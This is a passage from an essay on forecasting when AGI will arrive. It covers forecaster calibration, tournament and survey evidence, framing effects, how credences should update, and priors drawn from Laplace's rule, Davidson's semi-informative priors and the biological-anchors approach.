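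One outcome can still favor some forecasters over others. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 domain experts and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in geopolitical forecasting. One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If Bostrom affirms it, the experts will have given that outcome nine times the probability the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given that outcome only 1.09 times the probability the experts did (0.99/0.91), and we will have learned almost nothing about which group was better calibrated. Either result will also depend on what Bostrom counts as AGI. People already disagree about whether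 AGI exists, so even this outcome may stay in dispute.

So "calibrated" has to describe the forecaster rather than the forecast. We test people on questions that resolve, then assume that their calibration carries over to AGI. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu's *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* describes growing evidence that forecasting skill is a stable trait and that people with accurate records tend to keep them, but its own data come from two seasons of one geopolitical tournament. For AGI, the skill would have to carry over from politics to technology, and from questions that resolve fairly soon to one that might take decades. Sarma and colleagues add that AI researchers and superforecasters each lack the other's expertise, and that there is no empirical basis for deciding whether knowledge of the subject or skill at forecasting matters more.

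### Long-range forecasts that have come due

In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser tried to find out how well forecasts made at least ten years ahead had done, but he learned little from them, as he explains in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. Many were too vague to judge. For example, a 1964 forecast said that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and it isn't clear whether a chess program would count. Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, which are needed to judge calibration. If half of someone's predictions come true, their calibration is excellent if they were 50% confident in each, but terrible if they were 90% confident. Even precise forecasts are hard to assess without a baseline, because someone can build an impressive record by predicting only easy things.

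Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) provided better evidence a few years later in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They scored probabilities that 13 people gave in 1988 and 34 people gave in 1997. Both groups forecast which countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders.

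Specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 on nuclear weapons, against 0.057 for everyone else. Nearly all of the difference was in refinement. The calibration scores were 0.002 and 0.003, so both groups' probabilities were typically about five percentage points from the observed frequencies. Specialists had no advantage on borders (0.097 against 0.092), where errors grew with forecast length 2.5 times as fast as they did for nuclear weapons.

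Five points is very good for forecasts that looked up to 25 years ahead, and it counts against the view that long-range forecasting is hopeless, but it doesn't tell us much about AGI. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving variables to give the forecasters a "sporting chance". Only 5 of the 42 possible nuclear changes happened within 25 years, and 65% of all the answers were zero. People who answer "zero" about things that rarely happen will look well calibrated, but that strategy isn't available for most credences about AGI, which are nearer the middle of the scale. The specialists were also mainly good at telling countries like Pakistan apart from countries like Sweden, whereas a person forecasting AGI has only one event to consider.

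For AI itself, the longest record comes from Armstrong and Sotala's 2015 study of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Sarma and colleagues quote its finding that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". That finding is a good reason not to trust a date just because an expert gave it, but it is weaker evidence about calibration, since past predictions of AI were mostly informal and had fuzzy targets. A prediction can also resemble past failures and still be right. If AGI arrives in 2035, a forecast of "in 20 years" made in 2015 will have been correct, even though the same forecast made in 1975 was wrong.

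### Forecasts of recent AI progress

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had resolved, including four about how well AI would do on tests. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
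| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' credences would have implied a chance of about 1 in 30,000 that all four would happen. They were far from independent, because language models improved faster than expected and that raised every score at once. The four results therefore amount to something like one large surprise. Such correlation makes a forecasting record much less informative than it looks. Twenty claims whose outcomes have a pairwise correlation of 0.3 provide about as much evidence about calibration as three independent claims.

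Even one large surprise is a reason to suspect that these groups expect AI to improve too slowly. But they don't always underestimate technology, since they overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. Superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes, domain experts' was 0.60 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Individual participants also failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, which is modestly encouraging for people who forecast AI that way. The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that simple algorithms did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving variables or unlikely events.

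The institute's newer panel has also been too cautious. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% a few weeks after the survey closed. The forecast was wrong, but two or three lucky solutions make a large difference to this percentage. A commenter on the article pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four leading models before it had solved one each, and three different problems between them.

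In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, that an AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was still below the experts' and superforecasters' medians, but more than 80% of the increase that the experts expected by December had happened within 18 days. The Forecasting Research Institute kept the survey open until 11 May, so some panelists may have answered after seeing the result.

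The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario is harder to judge because it describes a single path and doesn't give a probability for each step. The group has graded it against events, which can measure pace. If something that the scenario puts 12 months away takes 18, progress is running at two-thirds of the predicted speed. But grading can't measure calibration without the missing probabilities. If a scenario had 20 independent steps and its writers considered each one 80% likely, they should expect four to be wrong and would have only about a 1% chance of getting all 20 right. A reader who didn't know about the 80% couldn't tell whether four mistakes were too many.

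### When the wording changes the answer

Some evidence about calibration is available before the outcome is known. If people give an event a 60% chance when asked one way and 40% when asked another, the two answers can't both be right. Their average Brier score will be 0.26 whether or not the event happens, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by answering 50% both times.

AGI surveys show this kind of incoherence on a large scale. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 24 years away, so the framing effects of ten to fifteen years that Sarma and colleagues describe can lengthen or shorten that forecast by about half. When a survey assigns wordings at random, these effects can appear without any respondent contradicting themselves. But two large random groups should hold roughly the same opinions, so if their answers differ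 by a decade, the difference comes from the wording.

The effect can be much bigger for small probabilities. In a 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered with a percentage. The median was 1 in 15 million when the question asked for odds of "1 in X" and included examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. This is probably partly because people find very small numbers hard to express, which is a bigger problem for claims that AGI has a 1% or 0.1% chance of arriving within a few years than for a credence like 40%.

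Median forecasts also changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2060 to 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and from 2164 to 2116 for full automation of labor. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, and forecasts should change with new evidence, so a 13-year shift in one year isn't incoherent in the way a framing effect is. But it suggests that respondents either gave too little weight in 2022 to the possibility of such news or overreacted when it came.

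Researchers sometimes can't be sure what question people answered. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, so they weren't careless. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would then choose each description as the best match. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, which the institute at first reported as the *chance* of rapid progress.

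Critics pointed out that a share of votes isn't a probability. A panelist might give rapid progress a credence of only 10%, and expect 80% of colleagues to choose it if it happens and 17% if it doesn't. That panelist's best answer is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 17%, or about 23%. The institute corrected its wording, but at least one panelist admitted he had also misread the question, and others may have. The researchers' design was sensible because it lets them count the votes in 2030 and score the answers. But nobody can now recover the panelists' credences in rapid progress from that 23%.

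Forecasters can check their answers for a related mistake. Tetlock and colleagues describe a well-established tendency to underestimate how quickly risk adds up over time. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in the next five years and the hazard rate stays constant, it has a 41% chance of arriving within 25 years (1 − 0.9⁵). Someone who says 10% for five years and 15% for 25 is implying that the hazard rate will fall from about 2% a year to about 0.3%. That could be reasonable if, for example, they believe current methods will either succeed soon or stall. But if they have never thought about it, at least one of the two numbers is probably wrong.

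### How a credence should change over time

A credence should already reflect the news you expect. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that next year's AI models will be impressive enough to raise your credence in AGI by 2040 to 61%, and a 70% chance that they will disappoint you and lower it to 31%. Your credence today should be 0.3 × 61% + 0.7 × 31%, which is 40%. If you gave 40% today but expected to give 50% on average next year, you would have no reason to wait to raise it. You can expect your credence to change, but the average of the changes you expect, weighted by their probabilities, should be zero.

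A credence about AGI can also be tested before AGI arrives. If a credence starts at p and changes only in response to real news, the squares of its changes until the question resolves should add up to p(1 − p) on average. For p = 0.4 that is 0.24, or about 24 changes of ten percentage points each. A forecaster whose credence moves up or down by ten points every month for five years has made 60 such changes and is probably overreacting to the news.

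The *median date* can move later in a predictable way, even when the probability of AGI by a fixed date does not drift predictably. Take the forecaster from earlier who puts the hazard rate at 5% in every year from 2027 on. The median is 2040, and the probability of AGI by the end of 2040 is 51.2%. There is a 95% chance that 2027 passes without AGI, in which case the median becomes 2041 and the probability of AGI by the end of 2040 falls to 48.7%. There is a 5% chance that AGI arrives in 2027, in which case that probability rises to 100%. The expected probability after 2027 is therefore 0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 48.7%, which is still 51.2%.

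More generally, if a period that had probability q of bringing AGI passes without it, the new median is the date at which the old distribution reached 50% + q/2. The Metaculus forecast that TechBullion reported in April 2026 gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. The probability rises by about six percentage points a year between those dates, so a year without AGI should move the median to where the old distribution reached about 53%, roughly six months later. A shift of that size would therefore have meant no news, and if the Metaculus median had instead stayed where it was from August 2025 to July 2026, that would have been a sign of mildly good news for early arrival.

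The Metaculus median can change without anyone changing their mind, because different people contribute to it over time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) therefore tracks individual forecasters. They mostly moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024. Almost all of those who changed their forecasts in 2025 moved them later, and everyone who made a change between January and April 2026 moved earlier. Some of the movement in 2025 came from a year passing without AGI. The movement in 2026 went against that effect, so it must have come from new evidence or a new interpretation of old evidence.

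Over a longer period, forecasts have mostly moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates using capability thresholds like those on Metaculus have shortened from 50 years to five, and they think the agreement between surveys, markets and models strengthens the signal. The shortening also means that earlier forecasts were too late, judged by later ones. Someone who expects to have an earlier date next year should adopt it now rather than extrapolate the trend in people's opinions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tries to do this by treating other people's changes as evidence.

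### What milestones can test

Forecasters can build a record faster by predicting developments that will come before AGI. For example, AI Digest ran a survey on AI progress in 2025 and reviewed the forecasts the following year with Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Annual surveys like this can show whether a forecaster consistently underestimates or overestimates progress on benchmarks, and whether their 80% intervals contain the result about 80% of the time.

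Forecasts of benchmark results can't test beliefs about what the benchmarks mean for AGI. Suppose two forecasters both give a 50% chance that by 2028 a model will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. One gives AGI by 2035 a 70% chance if this happens and 10% if it doesn't, for an overall credence of 40%. The other gives it 12% and 8%, for an overall credence of 10%. If a model reaches the milestone, both forecasters get a Brier score of 0.25, so their scores don't show which of them was right about AGI, and the gap between their credences in AGI grows from 30 points to 58.

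For *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters to predict how much AI progress would accelerate, and how this would affect society, given several hypothetical results. METR had found that people disagree significantly about what measurements of AI's research ability imply. Conditional forecasts at least record the disagreement before the results come in. Tetlock and colleagues suggest going further by having rival schools of thought negotiate bets on the questions that divide them and keep score publicly.

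The 2022 tournament provides the most direct evidence on whether short-range accuracy can settle long-range disputes. The Forecasting Research Institute found that correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of existential risk were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants held about the same range of views on long-term risks as the full group. This may be partly because the participants were so similar in skill, with only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups. Nobody knows yet which of the long-range estimates are right, so the result doesn't show that skill fails to carry over. But we can't currently use a good record on near-term questions to decide whose credence about the long term to adopt.

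Milestones closer to AGI would be more informative because there would be fewer steps left to argue about. A system that did all the work of an AI company's researchers would leave less room for disagreement than a high score on a programming test, but people would also have less time to act on the result.

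## Priors based on how long the search has lasted

Someone who knows nothing about how AI works can still know that researchers have been trying to build AGI since 1956 and haven't succeeded. Several methods turn those facts into a *prior*, the probability a person holds before considering other evidence. The arithmetic is simple enough that readers can see which assumptions produce the answer.

### Spreading belief evenly

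According to the *principle of indifference*, someone with no reason to favor any of several possibilities should give each the same probability. This works well for a die, whose six faces are an obvious list of possibilities, but there is no such list for the arrival of AGI.

Suppose AGI needs at most a trillion times (12 factors of ten) the compute of the largest training run so far, and arrives as soon as developers have enough. Suppose also that their compute grows by five factors of ten in the next ten years and by the other seven at a steady pace over the following fifty. A forecaster who knows only this could spread probability evenly in at least three ways.

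| Belief spread evenly over | AGI within 10 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| The 60 years | 17% | 30 years |
| The 12 factors of ten | 42% | 17 years |
| The amount of compute | 1 in 10 million | 58 years |

The last row is so extreme because 90% of the amounts up to the maximum lie within the final factor of ten. Ignorance alone is no reason to prefer any row over the others. Someone with an imprecise credence could keep all three, but their credence would then range from almost 0 to 42%.

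An even spread also needs an end date. Extending the 60 years to 120 would lower the first row's chance of success within ten years from 17% to 8%. With a fixed end date, the chance of success in the coming year rises after each year of failure, from 1/60 at the start to 1/30 after 30 years and to certainty in the last year. That makes sense if we know there is a deadline, but otherwise a long run of failures should probably make us less hopeful about the next year.

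### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. His method applies to AGI if we treat each year as a trial with the same unknown probability p of success. Laplace applied the principle of indifference to p itself, treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the first trial.

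For a given p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging this over all values of p gives:

P(n failures) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

The probability of n + 1 failures is likewise 1/(n + 2). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1), the probability of n failures, gives the probability that another failure follows the first n, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The probability that the next trial succeeds is therefore 1/(n + 2), which is *Laplace's rule of succession*.

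If 2026 ends without AGI, there will have been 70 yearly failures since 1956. Laplace's rule then gives AGI a 1/72 chance of arriving in the next year. After n failures, the chance of at least one success in the next m years is m/(n + m + 1), so the chance for the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%. The median wait is 71 years.

In 1956, however, with no failures yet to count, a forecaster using the same rule would have put the chance of AGI at 50% for the first year and 91% for the first ten. Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), considers this the rule's main problem and argues that it also makes the present figures too high. Under Laplace's rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it hasn't arrived yet. But people already knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

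The choice of trial is also a problem. Switching from yearly to monthly trials raises the probability for the first ten years from 91% to 99%. Years and months now give almost the same answer for the next ten years (12.3% and 12.5%), but counting work instead of time still makes a large difference. Starting from the end of 2020, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036 if each year is a trial, while Davidson gets 71% if each trial is a year of work by one researcher.

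The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a similar argument in 1993 that doesn't use trials. He assumed that we observe a thing at a random moment in its lifetime. This gives a 50% chance that we are in the middle half of that lifetime, in which case the time remaining is between one-third and three times the time elapsed. For a search that has lasted 70 years, that means another 23 to 210 years. The chance that it ends within the next ten years is 10/80, or 12.5%, almost exactly Laplace's figure.

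Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* gives a counterexample to this kind of reasoning. If a building has stood for a month, we don't expect it to come down in about another month, because we know how long buildings usually last. Elapsed time is a good guide only when we have little other evidence, or when something has already lasted much longer than we expected. Seventy years isn't surprisingly long for a goal as ambitious as AGI. Gott's argument also depends on what we measure. If the total amount of AI research ever done grows by 11% a year, it doubles in less than seven years, so measuring the search by research instead of time cuts the median wait from 70 years to less than seven.

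### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy defines AGI as software that matches any human at virtually every cognitive task and costs no more than paying a person to do the work. He asks what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much time, research and compute had gone into AI, and that AGI hadn't arrived. He generalizes Laplace's rule into what he calls a *semi-informative prior*, which has four inputs.

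The *first-trial probability*, 1/N, is the chance of success that the forecaster gives to the first trial. Laplace's rule fixes it at 1/2.

The number of *virtual successes*, v, controls how firmly the forecaster holds that opinion. As with the coin of unknown bias, the method adds imaginary results to the real record. Laplace's rule adds one success and one failure, while Davidson adds v successes and enough failures to make the initial share of successes 1/N. After n real failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is:

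v/(vN + n) = 1/(N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case in which N = 2 and v = 1. With N = 300, v = 1 and 70 failures, the probability for the next year is 1/370. When v = 1, the probability of success within the next m trials is m/(N + n + m − 1), so the figure for the next ten years is 10/379, or about 2.6%. The same formula gives the other rows of this table:

| First-trial probability | First ten years after 1956 | Next ten years, after 70 failures |
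|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

The table shows that a long record of failure is weak grounds for saying, as people sometimes do, that AGI is very unlikely to come soon. Even if we start from Laplace's absurd first-trial probability, seventy years of failure still leave a 12% chance of AGI in the next decade. A first-trial probability of 1/300 falls by only about a fifth, to 1/370. Someone who gives the next decade less than 1% must therefore have other evidence, or must think that in 1956 AGI already looked likely to take roughly a thousand years.

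Davidson chooses v by considering how much a run of failures should change a forecaster's mind. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and a hundred trials fail. With v = 0.1, the probability for the next trial drops to 1/1100, which he considers an overreaction because a hundred failures wouldn't be very surprising. With v = 10, it drops only to 1/110, which seems too small a change. With v = 1, it halves. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1, and the choice within that range hardly matters when the first-trial probability is low. At 1/300, moving from 1 to 0.5 lowers the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%.

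The *start of the regime* is the date before which failures give us almost no evidence. Davidson mostly uses 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded the field. One could argue for a much earlier start, because people have been trying to automate their work since the earliest societies. Counting every year since 5000 BC as a failed trial lowers the 4.2% to 0.22%. But technology advanced far more slowly in ancient times, so a year then should count for less. When Davidson weights years by their technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 amount to 139 trials and the figure is 3.1%. He also tries a start in 2000, around when computing power comparable to a human brain first became affordable, and gets 4.8%.

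The last input is the definition of a trial. It can be a calendar year, as in all these examples, or an increase in the research or compute that has gone into AI.

### Choosing a first-trial probability

The first-trial probability matters most, and Davidson estimates it from four *reference classes*, which are groups of past cases that resemble AGI in some respect.

| Reference class | Suggested first-trial probability | Weight |
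|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Some |
| Other high-impact technologies that scientists are working toward | Below 1/100 | Little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

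For the first class, he lists 11 scientific and technological advances with a median completion time of 75 years. The list contains only successes, so he adjusts for that and arrives at a 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to 1/300.

The second class has two members, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. Davidson again assumes that such events are more likely in years with more technological progress. This puts the modern annual probability between 1/130 and 1/40, much higher than two events in about 10,000 years would otherwise suggest. AGI is only one of the technologies that could cause the next transformation, so its probability should be lower.

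The third class is a check against applying the method too generously. A forecaster who treated every ambitious goal like AGI could predict far more breakthroughs per decade than have ever happened. The data are best for the conjectures. AI Impacts, a research group, found that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year, but proving a theorem probably isn't much like building AGI.

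Davidson's range is 1/1000 to 1/100, with a best guess of 1/300. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his estimates by a factor of three or more. At 1/300, the chance of AGI in the next five years is about 1.3%. This is close to the 1% minimum that Chappell proposed for superintelligence, but it is better supported because it is based on comparisons with other technologies and not on doubt alone.

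### Counting research or compute instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on AI should probably count for more than a year in the 1950s. Davidson nevertheless rejects the obvious way to account for this, which is to treat each researcher's year of work as a trial. When the number of researchers grows exponentially, this definition concentrates the probability around a particular period, but someone deeply uncertain about AGI has no reason to favor one period so strongly. It also keeps the chance of success in the next year just as high after a thousand years of failure.

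He prefers to define a trial as a fixed percentage increase in the total research done so far. This allows for diminishing returns, because a field that has done ten times as much work needs ten times as much new work to complete a trial. It also suits someone who doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the effort AGI requires.

Davidson takes 4.3% a year as typical growth for a research field, because the effective number of researchers in the United States grew at that rate from 1930 to 2014. He counts a year of growth at that rate as one trial. He estimates from the number of peer-reviewed papers that AI research has grown by about 11% a year, so each calendar year counts as about 2.5 trials. There had been about 160 failed trials by the end of 2020, and there will be another 40 trials by the end of 2036. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI in that period is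 40/499, or 8%, about twice the figure when each calendar year counts as one trial. For the ten years after 2026, the same growth rate gives about 5%, compared with 2.6% when each calendar year counts as one trial.

For compute, the trials are percentage increases in the largest amount used to train a model. To set their size, Davidson estimates how much compute is equivalent to a given amount of research. OpenAI had found that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 5.5 halvings. The total amount of AI research roughly doubled over the same period. Davidson therefore treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute, so a 20% increase in compute counts as roughly one trial.

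He also bases some estimates on the computation in human brains and in evolution. One of them spreads most of its probability evenly, on a log scale, between a low and a high estimate of the compute AGI needs. It gives a 15% chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest training run costs $100 million by then, and 29% if it costs $100 billion.

These are his probabilities of AGI by the end of 2036, assuming that it hadn't arrived by the end of 2020:

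| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Growth in total research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Growth in training compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| Weighted combination | 1% | 8% | 18% |

For the central combination, Davidson starts with a weight of 30% on each definition of a trial and 10% on AGI being impossible. He then adjusts the weights for the failure to build AGI by 2020, which counts most against the versions that made early success likely. This adjustment is another reason to avoid high first-trial probabilities, because they make 64 years of research without AGI strangely strong evidence that AGI is impossible. Someone who started with 20% on impossibility should have raised it to 23% by 2020 if their first-trial probability was 1/300, but to 67% if it was 1/10.

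The weighted probability of AGI by 2100 is 20% in the central case, 5% at the low end and 35% at the high end. In Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), the central probability reaches 10% in about 2044, and the median arrival date is after 2100.

Davidson chose 2036 to allow comparison with Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of at least 10% for transformative AI within 20 years. His central estimate of 8% is slightly lower and is now out of date. He calculated that it would fall to 4.6% if AGI hadn't arrived by 2025, largely because fewer years would remain.

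### Objections to the method

AI researchers build on earlier work, so their research isn't a series of independent trials with a constant chance of success, and AGI was surely less likely to arrive in 1957 than in 1970. Davidson accepts this and tests models in which AGI requires several separate achievements. He keeps the probability of success within the first 100 years the same across models, so that only the timing changes. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with 100, because these models move probability from the early years to later ones.

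This is a good answer for the person in isolation, who can't tell how many achievements are still missing, but it is less helpful to someone who thinks they can. Suppose three independent problems remain, and researchers have tried to solve each since 1956 without success. If Laplace's rule gives each a 20% chance of being solved by 2036, the chance that all three are solved by then is 0.8%. This figure is so low mainly because the problems are assumed to be independent. Under that assumption, even if researchers had already solved 997 problems out of 1,000, those successes would not change the estimate for the last three.

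The choice of reference classes is harder to defend. Reviewers of Davidson's report suggested adding hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, cheap gold from lead and flying to the moon. A forecaster who gave most weight to immortality would get a much lower probability of AGI, and nothing in the mathematics would show that this weighting was a mistake. Davidson replies that several weak comparisons are better than none, and he gives readers a tool for entering their own. He also proposes testing the method's calibration on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important.

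The reference classes are also too coarse to distinguish between definitions of AGI. A system that matches ordinary professionals and one that beats the top experts at everything fit the class "ambitious technology that a scientific field is trying to build" about equally well. A prior from this class would be much the same for both, even though forecasts for them could easily differ by years.

The method ignores what AI systems can do, which many people will find its strangest feature. Davidson excludes this evidence on purpose, and he acknowledges that some people consider it the most important evidence we have. In 2021 he thought that leaving it out made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were still far from AGI. Many current forecasters think that including it would now raise the probabilities. A person in isolation since 1956 wouldn't know about either judgment,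 so the 2.6% isn't a suitable credence for anyone who has followed AI.

A forecaster can still use the prior to work out how strong the other evidence must be. A probability of 2.6% for the next ten years means odds of about 1 to 37. To reach even odds, the forecaster needs evidence that is about 37 times as likely if AGI will arrive within ten years as if it won't. If the forecaster starts from the 5% based on research growth, evidence 19 times as likely is enough. Five independent observations that each doubled the odds would multiply them by 32, but a series of benchmark records may amount to only one or two independent observations.

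Forecasters also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Davidson's compute-based estimates are higher than his calendar-year ones because he expected training compute to grow quickly. Someone who starts from them has already counted that growth, so a scaling argument should change their forecast only if it adds something more, such as evidence about how much compute AGI requires.

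## What a scaling argument must establish, shown on biological anchors

To get from a graph of growing inputs to a year for AGI, a scaling argument needs five premises:

1. Developers keep increasing the inputs to AI, such as compute, data and research, at a rate we can estimate.
2. The relation between those inputs and performance holds beyond the range in which people have measured it.
3. The performance they measure rises and falls with the abilities that define AGI.
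4. We know what level of performance or inputs is enough for AGI, or can at least put bounds on it.
5. AGI doesn't require some further ability that more inputs won't produce.

The last premise is separate because a measure can predict most of the abilities in the definition and still miss one. For example, a model's scores on programming tests might rise along with its skill at most office work without showing whether it could learn a new job over several months.

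A forecaster who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, has a 33% credence in all five (0.8⁵). AGI could still arrive by a route that the argument leaves out, so 33% is not an upper limit on its probability. Suppose the forecaster uses the argument to assign a 60% chance of AGI by 2040 if the premises hold, and otherwise assigns 10%, perhaps from a prior based on how long researchers have been trying to build it. The overall credence is then 0.33 × 60% + 0.67 × 10%, or about 26%.

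### Trends and mechanisms

In *Biological Anchors* (2022), Scott Alexander imagines a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will build ships that travel through space. The scientist concludes that a ship as big as the Moon could do it, because the Moon does. The largest ship in 1858 was about 200 meters long. The scientist estimates that ship lengths double every 18 years and that the Moon is 350 kilometers across (about a tenth of its real size). That leaves 10.8 doublings, so the first spaceship should arrive in 2052. Alexander admits to fudging the numbers to get that year. The growth in ship length was real, but the scientist's mistake was to extend it without knowing what enables a ship to leave the Earth.

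Extrapolating a trend assumes the slope will stay the same. If we know why the slope has held, we can work out what would change it. For example, Yudkowsky asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil around 2004 why Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power per chip, should stay on the same track for decades after machines matched human intelligence. Kurzweil answered that faster research by AI would keep it on track. Yudkowsky thought this got the causes backwards, because human thinking produces the trend, so it should change once much faster thinkers take over the work.

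The link between compute and AI performance has a partial explanation. In 2007 the winners of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* explains that nobody then had a standard way to get better results by putting far more compute into one model. Deep learning later provided one. The researcher Mark Xu, whom Alexander quotes, suggests that every algorithm has a range in which extra compute helps a lot, after which returns diminish steeply, and that new algorithms mostly extend this range. Carl Shulman, another researcher, adds that more compute helps people find those algorithms by letting them run more experiments.

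If Xu and Shulman are right, performance should keep rising with compute as long as researchers keep finding algorithms that can use it, and should flatten if they stop finding them. This is more informative than a line on a graph, but it doesn't explain everything. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI, found it suspicious that one smooth relation between compute and performance should hold across very different algorithms.

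People who claim that scaling *can't* produce AGI need to name an ability that AGI requires and show that neither more compute and data nor modest changes in training would produce it. Showing that today's models lack the ability isn't enough. To conclude that AGI is far away, they also need a reason to think that the missing idea will take a long time to find.

Yudkowsky made a claim of this kind in 2021. He guessed that the GPT design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level one might expect of a GPT-4. He still expected AGI well before 2050, because he thought researchers would find something better. Models have improved a great deal since then, which counts against his guess. But developers have also changed how they train models, so nobody has run exactly the experiment he described.

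### The general form

*Algorithmic progress* is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a base year. If C(t) is the effective compute of the largest training run in year t, and R is the amount that AGI requires, then:

P(AGI by t) = P(C(t) ≥ R)

C(t) is the product of the money spent on the run, the number of operations a dollar buys and the efficiency of the algorithms. R is uncertain, so the forecaster spreads credence over its possible values and adds up the results. If R and C(t) are independent:

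P(AGI by t) = Σ P(R = r) × P(C(t) ≥ r)

The first premise provides C(t) and the fourth provides the distribution for R. The other three must hold for some amount of compute to be enough. A forecaster who doubts them can put some credence on R being infinite, and F(t) then levels off below 1.

If effective compute is C₀ today and grows by a constant factor g each year, it will reach the required level R in log(R/C₀) / log(g) years.

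### Cotra's anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report called *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, whose median Humbali wanted Yudkowsky to adopt. Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", meaning one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That event isn't the same as AGI, though Alexander thinks such a model would probably have to be about as smart as a person.

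Cotra started by estimating how much computation the brain does. It has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each of which spikes about once a second, and each spike does perhaps one floating-point operation (FLOP) of computation. That makes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, in the middle of the range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ that her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated. Human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones, so Cotra multiplied by ten, which gave 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for a model that could match the brain. A supercomputer in Japan could already do 10¹⁷, enough to run such a model, but training it would take far more computation.

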